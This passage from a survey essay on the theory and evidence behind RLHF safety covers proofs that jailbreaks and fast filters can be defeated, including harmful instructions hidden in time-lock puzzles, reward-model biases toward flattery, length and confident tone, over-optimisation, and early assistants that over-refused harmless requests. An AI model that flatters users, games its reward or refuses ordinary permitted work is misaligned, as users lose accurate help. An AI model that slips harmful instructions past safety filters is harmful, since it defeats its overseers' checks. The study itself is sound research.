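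The theorem's weak point is D. If V is 0.001 and D is 100, at least 90% of models are vulnerable. But if training placed every model in the out-of-reach region and spread them evenly there, D would be 1,000 and the bound would be zero. Safety training aims to concentrate models there, and the theorem applies only when it fails to do so. The number of harmful answers also matters less than the volume argument suggests. If a model gives one refusal a probability of 99.99%, its query risk is at most 0.01%, however many harmful answers share the rest.

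The theorem also takes ε as given. How far rewording moves a real model has to be measured, and it can differ between models and concepts. The result is conditional on both ε and D, although Su and colleagues call their theorem "Jailbreak is unavoidable" (a jailbreak is a deliberate defeat of a model's safeguards).

### Filters weaker than the model

If training can't guarantee safety on every prompt, a filter might catch the failures. Filters usually have to use less compute than the model they protect. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for some models no such filter can work.

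Their main theorem concerns a filter that checks prompts. Its developers can query the model while building the filter, but the filter cannot access the model's internals when in use. The filter must accept nearly all innocent prompts, because otherwise it could be safe simply by blocking everything. The theorem states that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a second source of prompts that make this model produce harmful answers, such that no filter significantly faster than the model can tell the two sources apart.

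The proof assumes the existence of time-lock puzzles, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. In the best-known design, the solver squares a number repeatedly, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by the product of two large primes. Someone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else apparently has to do the squarings one after another. Nobody has proved that there is no other shortcut, though cryptographers commonly rely on unproven assumptions of this kind.

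In the proof, a malicious user hides a harmful instruction inside a puzzle. Generating varied prompts involves many random choices, and these can encode the puzzle while the prompts still look ordinary. The model has time to solve the puzzle and follow the instruction, but a faster filter can't even detect the puzzle. Ball and colleagues also prove versions that defeat much slower filters and need weaker cryptographic assumptions, but these require the model to cooperate with the malicious user through a secret or public key.

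Filters that check answers have more information to work with, but Ball and colleagues prove that they have limits too. For every model, there is another of similar speed and a definition of harm under which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's, even if the filter runs longer than the model. The result depends on harm being hard to recognise. As Ball and colleagues point out, filtering answers is trivial when harm is easy to see. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The theorem therefore matters little for filtering insults and more for filtering advice whose effects appear only later.

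The premise most open to doubt is the model, which was constructed for the proof. Ball and colleagues concede that its behaviour may be contrived, but reply that flaws in cryptography have often looked artificial until someone exploited them, as in the 2016 theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum, a platform for automated contracts. That is a good reason not to ignore such flaws, but it doesn't show how often ordinary training creates them. The theorem shows that no fast filter can protect every possible model, but whether a particular filter protects a particular chatbot still has to be tested.

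The result also depends on the speed gap between the filter and the model. A developer could run a filter as capable as the model, but Ball and colleagues object that this filter would itself need to be aligned, and could be used in place of the model. Their theorems don't rule out methods that inspect the model's internals, and Ball and colleagues conclude that safety has to come from those methods.

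### Filters with a limited number of tries

Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026) consider training and filtering together in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*. They call training support-preserving if every answer possible before training remains possible afterwards. A filter may query the trained model up to q times per prompt before selecting an answer.

They offer three theorems with proof sketches. One restates the earlier point that harmful answers stay possible if training only multiplies their probabilities by positive numbers. Another makes harm depend on a function whose output looks random to anyone without a secret key, so no efficient filter can recognise the harm. This resembles the approach of Ball and colleagues and has the same weakness, which is that the model and the type of harm are designed for the proof.

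The remaining theorem concerns filters that learn only statistical summaries of the model's behaviour. For some definitions of harm, the rate of harmful behaviour after m queries is at least on the order of d/m, where d measures how complex the boundary between harmful and harmless behaviour can be. Doubling the number of queries halves this lower bound.

Dutt and colleagues conclude from these results that, for any given q, the harmful rate has a floor above zero. This is wrong as a general claim, because a filter that replaces every answer with the same refusal has a harmful rate of zero. Ball and colleagues avoid the problem by requiring their filter to accept innocent prompts. Dutt and colleagues need a similar restriction, such as requiring the filter to return one of the model's own answers.

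Their test filters do work that way. The simplest draws several answers, scores each for risk with a list of keywords, and returns the lowest-scoring one. The prompts came from a set of cybersecurity scenarios and a public collection of unsafe requests. The table gives the share of returned answers that the harm test flagged.

| Model | 1 query | 16 queries | 64 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 42% | 28% | 26% |
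| Nemotron-Super (70 billion) | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron-3-Super (120 billion) | 24% | 12% | 9% |

The other filters showed the same pattern, including one that combined several kinds of check. Dutt and colleagues describe the rates as levelling off above zero. That is fair for the smallest model, but the largest model's rate fell by a quarter between 16 queries and 64, the largest number tested.

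The harm test was also based on keywords, checking for signs of compliance, such as step-by-step instructions and hacking terms, and for typical refusal phrases. Such a test can flag a harmless explanation of how to defend a network and miss a dangerous answer in unusual words. If it wrongly flagged 9% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model would have a measured rate of 9%, and a filter could lower that rate only by blocking or changing some of those answers. The table therefore can't show that real harm levels off, or at what rate. Dutt and colleagues acknowledge that their floors are not definitive lower bounds.

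If every label were right, the plateau would mean either that some prompts produced flagged answers nearly every time or that the filter's risk score disagreed with the harm test. More draws do little about either problem. The tiny probabilities that training leaves on harmful answers would not produce a rate of 28%. If each prompt had a 42% query risk and the filter recognised harm perfectly, all 16 draws would be harmful only about once in a million prompts.

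### Why training carries over to new prompts

Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove a more encouraging theorem in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*. They compare a model trained on n prompts with the best possible model, using the RLHF objective averaged over all the prompts users might send. Their upper bound on the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, apart from logarithmic factors, so a hundred times as many prompts would make the bound about ten times smaller.

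The theorem represents every pair of prompt and answer as a list of numbers, called features, and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of them. It also requires feature coverage, which means that the features of any other prompt and answer must be almost entirely a combination of the feature differences seen between answers to the training prompts. The part left over must shrink at least as fast as 1/n.

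The proof uses algorithmic stability. Under feature coverage, replacing one training prompt with another hardly changes how the trained model performs on any prompt. The model's score on a prompt therefore depends little on whether that prompt was in the training set, so its average score on the training prompts is close to its average on new ones.

That result applies to a model that has fully optimised its score on the training prompts. For step-by-step training, Li and colleagues prove the same rate if the number of steps is n² when each step uses all the prompts, or n⁴ when each step uses one. With 10,000 prompts, that is 100 million steps in the first case and 10¹⁶ in the second. Fewer steps may be enough in practice, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

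The hardest assumption to accept is that training has access to the true reward, as Li and colleagues suppose. RLHF relies instead on a reward model fitted to noisy human choices. If the reward favours the wrong thing, better generalisation spreads the error to new prompts more reliably. Li and colleagues warn that biases in the data would carry over, and that people who rely on their bounds in safety-critical uses could underestimate errors. Their experiments were simulations with 24 and 32 features, so they support the algebra but provide no evidence about chatbots.

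### Average prompts and worst prompts

A guarantee on the average error across prompts still allows a model to always fail on a few of them, as in the earlier comparison of two chatbots. If the average error is e and a group of prompts makes up a share s of the total, the average error within that group can be as high as e/s. With an average error of 0.1%, the limit is 1% for a group that makes up a tenth of all prompts. For a group that makes up one prompt in a thousand, the limit is 100%, so the model could fail on every prompt in the group.

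Su and colleagues use the same division in a theorem about pretraining. They bound how far a model departs from its training text on harmful topics by dividing a bound on its average error by the share of prompts on those topics. A small error is undesirable in that setting because it means the model imitates the harmful text well. For safety training, the division shows how quickly an average guarantee weakens as prompts become rarer. If the average error were exactly 1/√n, the bound for a group making up one prompt in a million would not be useful until n exceeded a trillion.

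The prompts in Wolf and colleagues' theorem are rare by construction. A prompt that carries 14 units of evidence must be about a million times less probable under the good component than under the bad one. If ordinary users write text like the good component's, they almost never write such a prompt, and the model's behaviour on it barely affects the average.

The results also differ in the feature coverage they assume. Li and colleagues require coverage for every prompt and answer, so their theorem does not apply to inputs that training did not cover. A developer would need to find out whether a real chatbot meets this condition on prompts that are nonsensical or in a rare language. Even a model close to the optimum can give harmful answers, because the optimum itself leaves them possible.

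An average-case theorem could help establish an upper limit on harmful answers for a stated mix of prompts, if its assumptions held and the reward ranked answers correctly. The limit would apply only while users kept sending that mix, and anyone who searches for prompts that make the model fail changes the mix.

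## What preference data and reward models favour

A calculated limit on harmful answers holds only where the reward ranks safe answers above harmful ones. Researchers can test that ranking without training a chatbot, by examining people's comparisons and reward models' scores. These audits mostly measure style and flattery rather than dangerous instructions, but they still matter for safety because a reward that favours agreement also favours agreeing with a user's harmful plan.

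### Flattery in human comparisons

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for its source in the helpfulness comparisons that Anthropic had collected. They labelled the answers with features such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's views, then used a regression to estimate how much each feature changed the odds that people preferred an answer, holding the others fixed. Agreement with the user raised the odds somewhat and was consistently one of the most predictive features. Truthfulness also raised them, so the two conflict only when the user is wrong. Sharma and colleagues found that in such cases both people and reward models sometimes preferred a convincingly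 written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) qualifies this finding. It re-examined three sets of comparisons, including Anthropic's, using a grader that accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the size of the difference varied between datasets. The largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate. Agreeing with a user who is right is not flattery, so training on these comparisons encourages less flattery than the average difference suggests.

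Some ratings express no preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) describes raters who must choose between two routine greetings, or who are short of time and judge by surface features. Random choices mostly add noise, which more data can average out. Errors that raters share are a bigger problem. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that shared working conditions can push all raters in the same direction, and checking how often they agree then won't reveal the error. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for collecting comparisons in French, warns that people may also assume that a faster answer is more reliable, whatever its content.

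### Reward models compared with people

A reward model can add its own biases to those of the raters. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured this for five features: length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

For each feature, the team had GPT-4o answer 100 questions. GPT-4o then rewrote each answer to exaggerate the feature, and rewrote that version to remove it. In the jargon example, "healthy blood pressure" became "hemodynamic homeostasis". The team compared the two rewrites and left out the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both versions. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them.

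The reward models favoured the longer version in 60.1% of pairs, while people preferred it in 33.7%. They favoured jargon in 47.5% of pairs, compared with 20.9% for people. They favoured the vaguer version about 61% of the time, and their choices differed from people's in more than half of those pairs. They favoured lists in 89.5% of pairs, but people liked lists about as much, and the choices differed in only 12.6%. Across all five features, the choices differed in an average of 39.4% of pairs.

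In the sycophancy comparisons, people chose the more flattering version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. These similar rates can mislead, because people and the reward models disagreed on 40.6% of pairs, not much below the 50% expected if both had chosen at random. The commercial models acting as judges chose the more flattering version in about 75–85% of pairs.

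With 100 pairs per feature, the human rates are uncertain by roughly ten percentage points. The questions were all in English and had no follow-up, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because these needed expertise. In the appendix, the instruction printed for removing list structure is the one for removing flattery. This is probably a copying mistake, but if the team used that instruction, the list results would be unreliable.

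### From the training data to a habit

All four reward models had learned from the same comparisons, so Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of them. When only one of the two answers used a list, raters had chosen it 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time, although people mostly rejected jargon when the two answers differed in little else. In the training data, technical language probably accompanied something raters did like, such as expertise, and the reward models learned to reward the language itself.

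The other three biases, towards length, vagueness and sycophancy, are harder to trace. For each, the feature's correlation with people's choices was about the same in the training data as in the controlled pairs. People mostly preferred the shorter answer in the controlled pairs, so a simple preference for longer answers among raters is a poor explanation of the reward models' length bias. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with preference was +0.36 for the reward models and −0.12 for people.

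*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier evidence was mostly observational and did not trace the path from comparisons through a biased reward to the trained model. The formulas for the reward model and the optimum show how RLHF can amplify a preference. Suppose two answers differ only in whether they use a list, and raters choose the list 65.5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the list an advantage of 0.64 points. If the base model uses lists half the time, the optimal model uses them 65.5% of the time at β = 1, matching the raters, and 99.8% of the time at β = 0.1. With the same base rate and β = 0.1, the much weaker preference for jargon, 54.4%, would produce jargon in 85% of answers. Real answers differ in many ways, so these figures are not predictions, but they show that a reward model can reproduce raters' choices perfectly while the language model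 trained on it greatly exaggerates them.

### The preference for typical text

Raters also tend to favour familiar text. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this typicality bias, explain it using well-established findings from cognitive psychology, and verify it on preference datasets. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises the finding by saying that people tend to prefer answers to which base models assign higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct.

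Suppose the reward is an answer's true quality plus a bonus of α × log π_base(y), where α measures the strength of the bias. In the formula for the optimum, this bonus raises the base probability to the power 1 + α/β. If one of two equally good answers is twice as probable as the other under the base model, their odds stay at 2 to 1 without the bonus. With the bonus, the odds become 4 to 1 when α and β are both 0.1, and lowering β to 0.02 makes them 64 to 1. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because the reward model has estimated the raters' taste correctly.

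This preference for typical answers does little harm when the typical answer is good, but it favours a common misconception over a less familiar correction. Replacing people with AI judges may not remove it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that such judges prefer text they find easy to predict, whoever wrote it. The paper itself finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes which text the model prefers as a judge.

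### Biases in newer reward models

Developers have tried to remove the known biases and have sometimes overcorrected. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. For school maths problems, they paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct answer that was either concise (about 171 words) or padded (about 477 words). An unbiased model would pick the correct answer equally often either way.

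The oldest reward model tested picked an answer more often when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to discourage a preference for length, picked a padded answer less often, and sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

All five models also penalised expressions of doubt. They scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with an admission of uncertainty. When the correct answer included such an admission, the models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average. Training a chatbot on such a reward would encourage it to sound certain when it is wrong, which is a safety problem if the question is about a drug dose.

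A reward model represents each answer internally as a long list of numbers. Fein and colleagues compared the average lists for answers with and without a feature, then removed the direction of the difference from the model's calculations. This reduced biases related to length, expressions of doubt and the order of the answers. The method did not work well on sycophancy or on a preference for the writing style of particular language models, probably because no single direction captures them.

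### Over-optimisation

In over-optimisation, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton documented the pattern in 2022, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues later offered a mathematical explanation.

Their Proposition 3 compares two optimal models with the same β, one trained on the true reward and the other on a learned reward. Let N(y) be the error for answer y, meaning the learned reward minus the true one. The true reward lost because of the error is

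Cov( r_true(y), w(y) × (1 − exp(N(y)/β) / M) )

Cov is the covariance over the base model's answers, and it is positive when two quantities tend to rise together. The weight w(y) is the factor by which training on the true reward would change an answer's probability. M is the average of exp(N/β) over the answers of the model trained on the true reward. If every answer has the same error N, exp(N/β) equals M and the errors cause no loss. If the errors differ, a smaller β magnifies the differences in exp(N/β).

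A hypothetical base model gives a good answer 50% of the time, a mediocre one 49% and a flattering but harmful one 1%. The answers' true rewards are 2, 0 and −4. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the flattering answer a 3.

| Model | Share of flattering answers | Learned reward | True reward | True reward without the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1.0% | 1.03 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
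| β = 2 | 2.4% | 1.51 | 1.34 | 1.47 |
| β = 1 | 4.6% | 1.82 | 1.50 | 1.77 |
| β = 0.5 | 12.7% | 2.10 | 1.21 | 1.96 |
| β = 0.25 | 52.2% | 2.52 | −1.13 | 2.00 |
| β = 0.1 | 99.8% | 3.00 | −3.99 | 2.00 |

At first, training replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Further training mostly replaces good answers with flattering ones, so the true reward falls while the learned reward continues to rise. The difference between the last two columns is the loss that Proposition 3 calculates. A developer who sees only the learned reward would choose the worst model in the table.

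The factor exp(N/β) grows exponentially as β decreases, which is how Monteiro Paes and colleagues describe the effect of the error, but the loss itself can't exceed the range of true rewards. In the example, it levels off at about 6 points. The proposition also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which PPO and GRPO did not do in the paper's experiments. Monteiro Paes and colleagues note that they treat the errors of different reward models as averaging out to zero, and they leave systematic biases to future work. The equation holds for any fixed error, but the assumption matters for their argument that averaging several reward models helps, because averaging can't remove a bias that all the models share.

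### When one correction creates another bias

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows how subtracting a known bias from the reward can go wrong. Features of answers tend to occur together, so when a correction stops one of them from earning reward, optimisation can shift to another. The paper calls this reward bias substitution.

The main experiment used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter model, with a penalty of up to 8 reward points for every 100 tokens. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 tokens to 170, but the model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Its confidence also became a poorer guide to whether it was right. Multiple-choice accuracy did not change, and training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy.

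Lamparth and colleagues attribute the fall in accuracy to the length penalty discouraging hedging, which leaves a confident tone that reward models favour. This fits the bias against doubt in the earlier audit, but it may not explain the whole fall. Confidence rose only slightly, and a model under pressure to be brief may also drop useful reasoning. The experiment clearly shows that the penalty caused damage elsewhere, but it is less clear how.

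A length penalty might also encourage sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts whose writers had been judged by other users to be at fault. After adjusting for model and prompt, answers that endorsed the writer were about 125 characters shorter than the others. However, they found no significant change in sycophancy in their training experiment.

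Audits of the reward model can't reliably detect substitution. An audit scores a fixed set of answers, but training moves the language model towards the highest-scoring answers, and the audit may include few of those. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward, correction and audit results can accompany four different outcomes: a clean success, a success with side effects, substitution, or an overcorrection that lowers true quality. Only the base model differs between the four cases, so even knowing the true quality of every audited answer wouldn't distinguish them.

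This is less surprising given that the optimum depends on the base model as well as the reward. An audit measures the reward but not how often the base model produces each kind of answer, so it can't be used to predict how strongly a trained model will show a bias. The strength of the bias also depends on β and on how close training comes to the optimum.

One published correction for length bias reduced the overall correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037 on a standard set of prompts. But among answers to the same prompt, the four strongest reward models all ended up favouring shorter answers, and in three of them the length bias was stronger than before the correction. The same-prompt result matters more because training and best-of-N compare answers to the same prompt.

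Lamparth and colleagues recommend testing a corrected reward by using it in a short training run or with best-of-N sampling, and measuring other features as well as the one the correction targeted. This test covers only the features that researchers think to measure. None of the 30 published works they surveyed reported enough evidence to establish a clean success.

### Approval and safety

Critics argue that RLHF might not produce a safe model even if the reward model matched its raters perfectly and training did not exaggerate their preferences. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2025), in *Helpful, harmless, honest?*, object that RLHF measures harmlessness by asking people to judge isolated examples, while many harms arise from how people and institutions use a system. Raters may also be unaware of research on those harms. In one instruction, Anthropic asked an AI judge which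 answer a "wise, ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely give. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues reply that these virtues can conflict, and that nobody has shown that following them makes answers less harmful; a polite answer, for example, can contain dangerous advice.

In a 2023 survey, Casper and colleagues divided the technical problems of RLHF into those of collecting feedback, training the reward model and training the language model. They considered some of these problems solvable within RLHF and others fundamental, meaning that solving them requires a different method.

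The criticism also concerns whose approval counts. InstructGPT combined the judgements of about 40 contractors in a single reward model. If 60% of raters prefer one answer and 40% another, and the base model gives both equally often, the optimal model with a KL penalty coefficient of β = 0.1 gives the majority's choice 98% of the time. More representative raters would change which answer wins, but the minority's choice would still almost disappear. Collecting comparisons in more languages, as the French government does, therefore helps only with making the raters more representative.

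Developers can reply that they no longer rely on contractors' personal tastes. Anthropic and OpenAI have published written principles that tell their models to avoid empty flattery, and AI judges can apply such rules to far more answers than people can. For technical subjects, developers can hire experts. In the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the three researchers who judged vagueness agreed with the majority 85.7% of the time, compared with 72–81% for the paid raters who judged the other features. This offers some support for using experts, but the comparison is imperfect because the features differed and the researchers had designed the study.

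Written rules are a reasonable answer to the complaint that "harmless" is too vague. The finding that AI judges often prefer flattery doesn't refute them, because the instructions in that test were only to pick the better answer, with no rule against flattery. But the developer still decides what the rules are, and rules don't supply missing context. A rater who sees a single reply can't know that the user has been seeking the same reassurance for weeks, even with expertise or a more detailed rubric.

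## Experiments on refusals and style before and after training

Reward models' scores indicate which way training will push a language model, but measuring how far it moved requires testing the trained model. The most useful experiments compare versions of one model that differ in a single stage of training. Most chatbots learn from example answers before preference training, and those examples can also teach a model to refuse requests or write like an assistant. A pretrained model has had neither kind of training, so differences between it and the finished chatbot can't be attributed to RLHF alone.

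### What changed in InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues compared four versions of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3: the pretrained model, the same model prompted to follow instructions, a version trained on the contractors' example answers, and InstructGPT, which was trained on example answers and then with reinforcement learning. The test prompts came from customers whose data OpenAI had kept out of training.

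Contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to the pretrained model's 85% of the time and to the prompted model's 71% of the time. They preferred its answers to the example-trained version's about 73% of the time. This last comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because InstructGPT started from the example-trained version. Contractors who had supplied no training data had similar preferences. InstructGPT also made up facts less often than GPT-3 (21% of answers against 41%) on tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt.

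The results on toxic language were weaker. The team gave three of the models 1,729 text openings to continue, with and without an instruction to be respectful. With the instruction, InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic continuations than GPT-3. Without it, the two were about equally toxic. When told to be toxic, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3, so it seems to have learned to follow instructions rather than to avoid toxic language. The version trained on examples was the least toxic of all, so RLHF did not reduce toxicity further. However, people liked that version's continuations least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that many were very short or broken.

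InstructGPT is weak evidence about refusals because OpenAI prioritized helpfulness during training and left the refusal of harmful requests for later work. In most cases the model did what the user asked, even when that could cause harm.

### How harmlessness comparisons produced refusals

Bai and colleagues trained for harmlessness directly. Their crowdworkers held conversations with a 52-billion-parameter model and saw two possible answers at each turn. In one task, they asked for help and chose the more helpful answer. In the other, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful answer, which was used to train the reward model to score such answers low. The core data contained 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons.

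The team then trained some models on both sets and others on the helpfulness data alone. All started from the same model, which had learned to reproduce the predictions a pretrained model makes when its input begins with a prompt designed to elicit helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. Bai and colleagues regard this step as close to ordinary prompting. The starting model had not learned from example answers written by people.

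The models trained only for helpfulness were far easier to provoke into harmful answers than those trained on both sets of preferences. The models trained on both were still very helpful, although crowdworkers who judged helpfulness alone preferred the helpfulness-only models. Both kinds had the same starting model and training method, so the difference in harmful answers must come mainly from the preferences.

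Some refusals were excessive, and early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues attribute this to how easily a model can do well in harmlessness comparisons by refusing. An answer such as "I can't answer that" probably scores very well on a harmful request, and a model only has to recognise that the request is harmful to produce it. Helpfulness is harder to learn. In one training run, the model's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range found in the comparison data, while its helpfulness scores stayed in the ordinary part of their range.

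The way the team collected comparisons made the problem worse. Crowdworkers who were trying to provoke the model picked the more harmful answer, and the conversation continued from there. Beyond the first turn, the model could learn from the data what to avoid, but it saw few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. Bai and colleagues had hoped the model would act something like a hostage negotiator, explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the user out of it, but it shut the conversation down instead.

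They partly fixed this by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts, but some evasiveness remained. When asked who the most beautiful person is, the finished assistant apologised and said it had no criteria for deciding. When asked whether two men should be allowed to marry, it said it had no opinion, then gave the legal position and some polling. The team could produce models that avoided almost every sensitive topic or models that almost always engaged by changing the balance between the two goals.

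They also measured the conflict in the reward models themselves. They trained each model on 42,000 comparisons and varied the harmlessness share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten points. A model trained on only one type of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other. If helpfulness and harmlessness were unrelated, it would have scored about 50%. The lower score means it had learned a rule that the other data reverse, presumably that engaging with a request is better than declining it (from helpfulness data) or worse (from harmlessness data).

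Training on a mixture of both kinds of comparison largely solved this, and larger reward models handled the mixture better. When the team gave harmlessness comparisons ten times the weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion. Part of the trade-off therefore arises because models fail to tell dangerous requests from harmless ones, which should happen less as they improve. Bai and colleagues still expected some of the trade-off to remain, because caution makes a model less helpful when a request is borderline.

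They wrote that they had "essentially focused on the average-case behavior" of their models, and they left the worst case as a next step. Their comparisons show only that preference training made harmful answers rarer on prompts like those the crowdworkers wrote.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is the refusal of a harmless request, usually because it resembles a harmful one. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks for a sentiment analysis of the sentence "How to kill a person?" Refusing this request is a mistake because labelling the sentence as positive or negative doesn't help anyone commit murder.

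The formula for the optimum shows how the same training pressure can cause both correct and mistaken refusals. Suppose a base model refuses any given request 2% of the time. When a user asks how to poison a neighbour's dog, a reward model trained on harmlessness comparisons scores a refusal 5 points above an answer. When a dog owner asks which garden plants can poison a dog, the reward model still scores a refusal 2.5 points above an answer because the wording is similar.

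| Request | Lead of refusal over answer | Refusals at β = 1 | Refusals at β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison a neighbour's dog | 5 | 75% | 99.8% |
| Which garden plants can poison a dog | 2.5 | 20% | 75% |
| Same question, after helpfulness comparisons | −1 | 0.7% | 0.3% |

Stronger optimisation makes the correct refusal almost certain, but it also makes the model refuse three in four dog owners. Weaker optimisation would help the owners, but it would help the poisoner too. The last row assumes the developer has added comparisons in which people preferred a useful answer over a refusal when the owner asked. Refusing the owner now scores a point below answering, so stronger optimisation makes mistaken refusals rarer. Over-refusal of this type is therefore a fault in the reward, and changing β can only trade one error for the other.

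A test of harmful prompts alone would give a perfect score to a model that refused everything. The benchmark XSTest (2024) therefore pairs safe prompts with unsafe ones that resemble them, so that a model has to go by meaning and not by alarming words. OR-Bench (2025) tests over-refusal at a much larger scale, with 80,000 automatically generated prompts.

Maskey and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a finished chat model, by placing XSTest's sensitive but safe phrasing inside legitimate tasks such as translation and sentiment analysis. They also gave the model ordinary harmless text and directly harmful instructions. A second AI model, GPT-4o, sorted the replies into answers, direct refusals and indirect refusals. Counting only direct refusals would miss the kind of evasive replies that troubled Anthropic in 2022.

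In Maskey and colleagues' baseline test, the model refused 68% of the harmful requests and none of the ordinary harmless ones, but it also refused some legitimate tasks whose text looked dangerous. One model can therefore be too strict and too lenient at once, which is hard to explain if safety training just sets a general level of caution. They didn't test any version of the model from before its training, so their results don't show which stage caused either error.

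Refusal rates on these benchmarks also overstate what ordinary users experience, because the prompts were chosen for looking harmful. If one harmless request in a hundred looked like a benchmark prompt, and a model refused 10% of those, it would wrongly refuse a user about once in a thousand requests. Those refusals would still burden people whose work involves such language, such as nurses who ask about overdoses.

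Developers have tried to reduce over-refusal with both preference training and fine-tuning. Maskey and colleagues list POROver, which applies preference training to answers generated for that purpose, and FalseReject, which fine-tunes models on harmless queries that they tend to refuse.

### Tone, hedging and length

The clearest measured change in tone is that models become more positive. Bai and colleagues had plain and preference-trained models complete sentences about people of various races and religions, then scored the sentiment with a separate program. Preference training raised the scores for every group, but it was less clear whether the differences between groups changed.

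The gender results suggest that a model's tone can change while its bias remains. The preference-trained models were more than ten times less likely than the others to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word. When Bai and colleagues rephrased the test so that gendered words came naturally, the models' biases closely tracked those of the underlying language models. They worried that their methods might align models only "on the surface".

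While Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI were training GPT-2 on human preferences, a bug reversed the sign of the reward, which accidentally tested whether the reward determines the tone. Bai and colleagues recount that the resulting model wrote text with negative sentiment but still in natural language. The same training can thus push tone in either direction.

InstructGPT expressed doubt differently from GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues asked both models what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed. GPT-3 replied that the pumpkin, being a strong magnet, would pull the cannonball in. InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict the outcome because too many factors were involved. The researchers suspect that their instructions contributed to this hedging, because they had told contractors to reward humility about what can be known. If so, the hedging arose partly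 because the reward favoured the wrong behaviour.

InstructGPT could also be too agreeable. When a user asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories, including that socks might fuel the body. The researchers suspect this happened because few training prompts contained a false premise. Both explanations are guesses, because the team did not retrain the model with different instructions or more false premises to see whether the behaviour went away. The team also chose the prompts to illustrate known weaknesses.

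More recent evidence shows that preference training does not always change a model's confidence. In the training runs by Lamparth and colleagues, confidence rose only under the length penalty. But the runs started from a finished chat model, which may already have learned the habits that such training teaches. The result therefore shows only the effect of another 600 steps of training after the first round.

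The same paper cites earlier findings that models become wordier after both RLHF and DPO, which fits the tendency of many reward models to score longer responses higher. These reward models also tend to score lists higher, which is a reason to expect a similar change in formatting but doesn't show how large it would be.

In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much of the overall change from training is a matter of style. They isolated the part of a finished model's training that only changes how the last step selects tokens, added that part alone to other models, and compared the results with fully trained models. This stylistic part accounted for a large share of the effect, especially in tests of safety and toxic language, but tasks that needed reasoning or an understanding of context depended on deeper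 changes. The stylistic part could also be extracted from a small model and applied to a larger one.

That finding helps explain why refusals and a polite tone are comparatively easy to teach. But Chen and colleagues compare models before and after all of their fine-tuning, so the change in style they measure could come from training on example answers, on preferences or on both.

### A narrower range of answers

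A preference-trained model usually gives less varied answers than the model it started from. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with training on example answers alone and with best-of-N sampling. Models trained with RLHF performed better on inputs unlike those in training, but their outputs were less diverse.

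The loss of diversity took two forms, according to the summary in Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* The model's answers to a single prompt became more alike, and so did its answers to different prompts. The first is expected because the KL-penalised optimum concentrates probability on high-scoring answers. The second suggests that a model can acquire a single style that it uses whatever the prompt.

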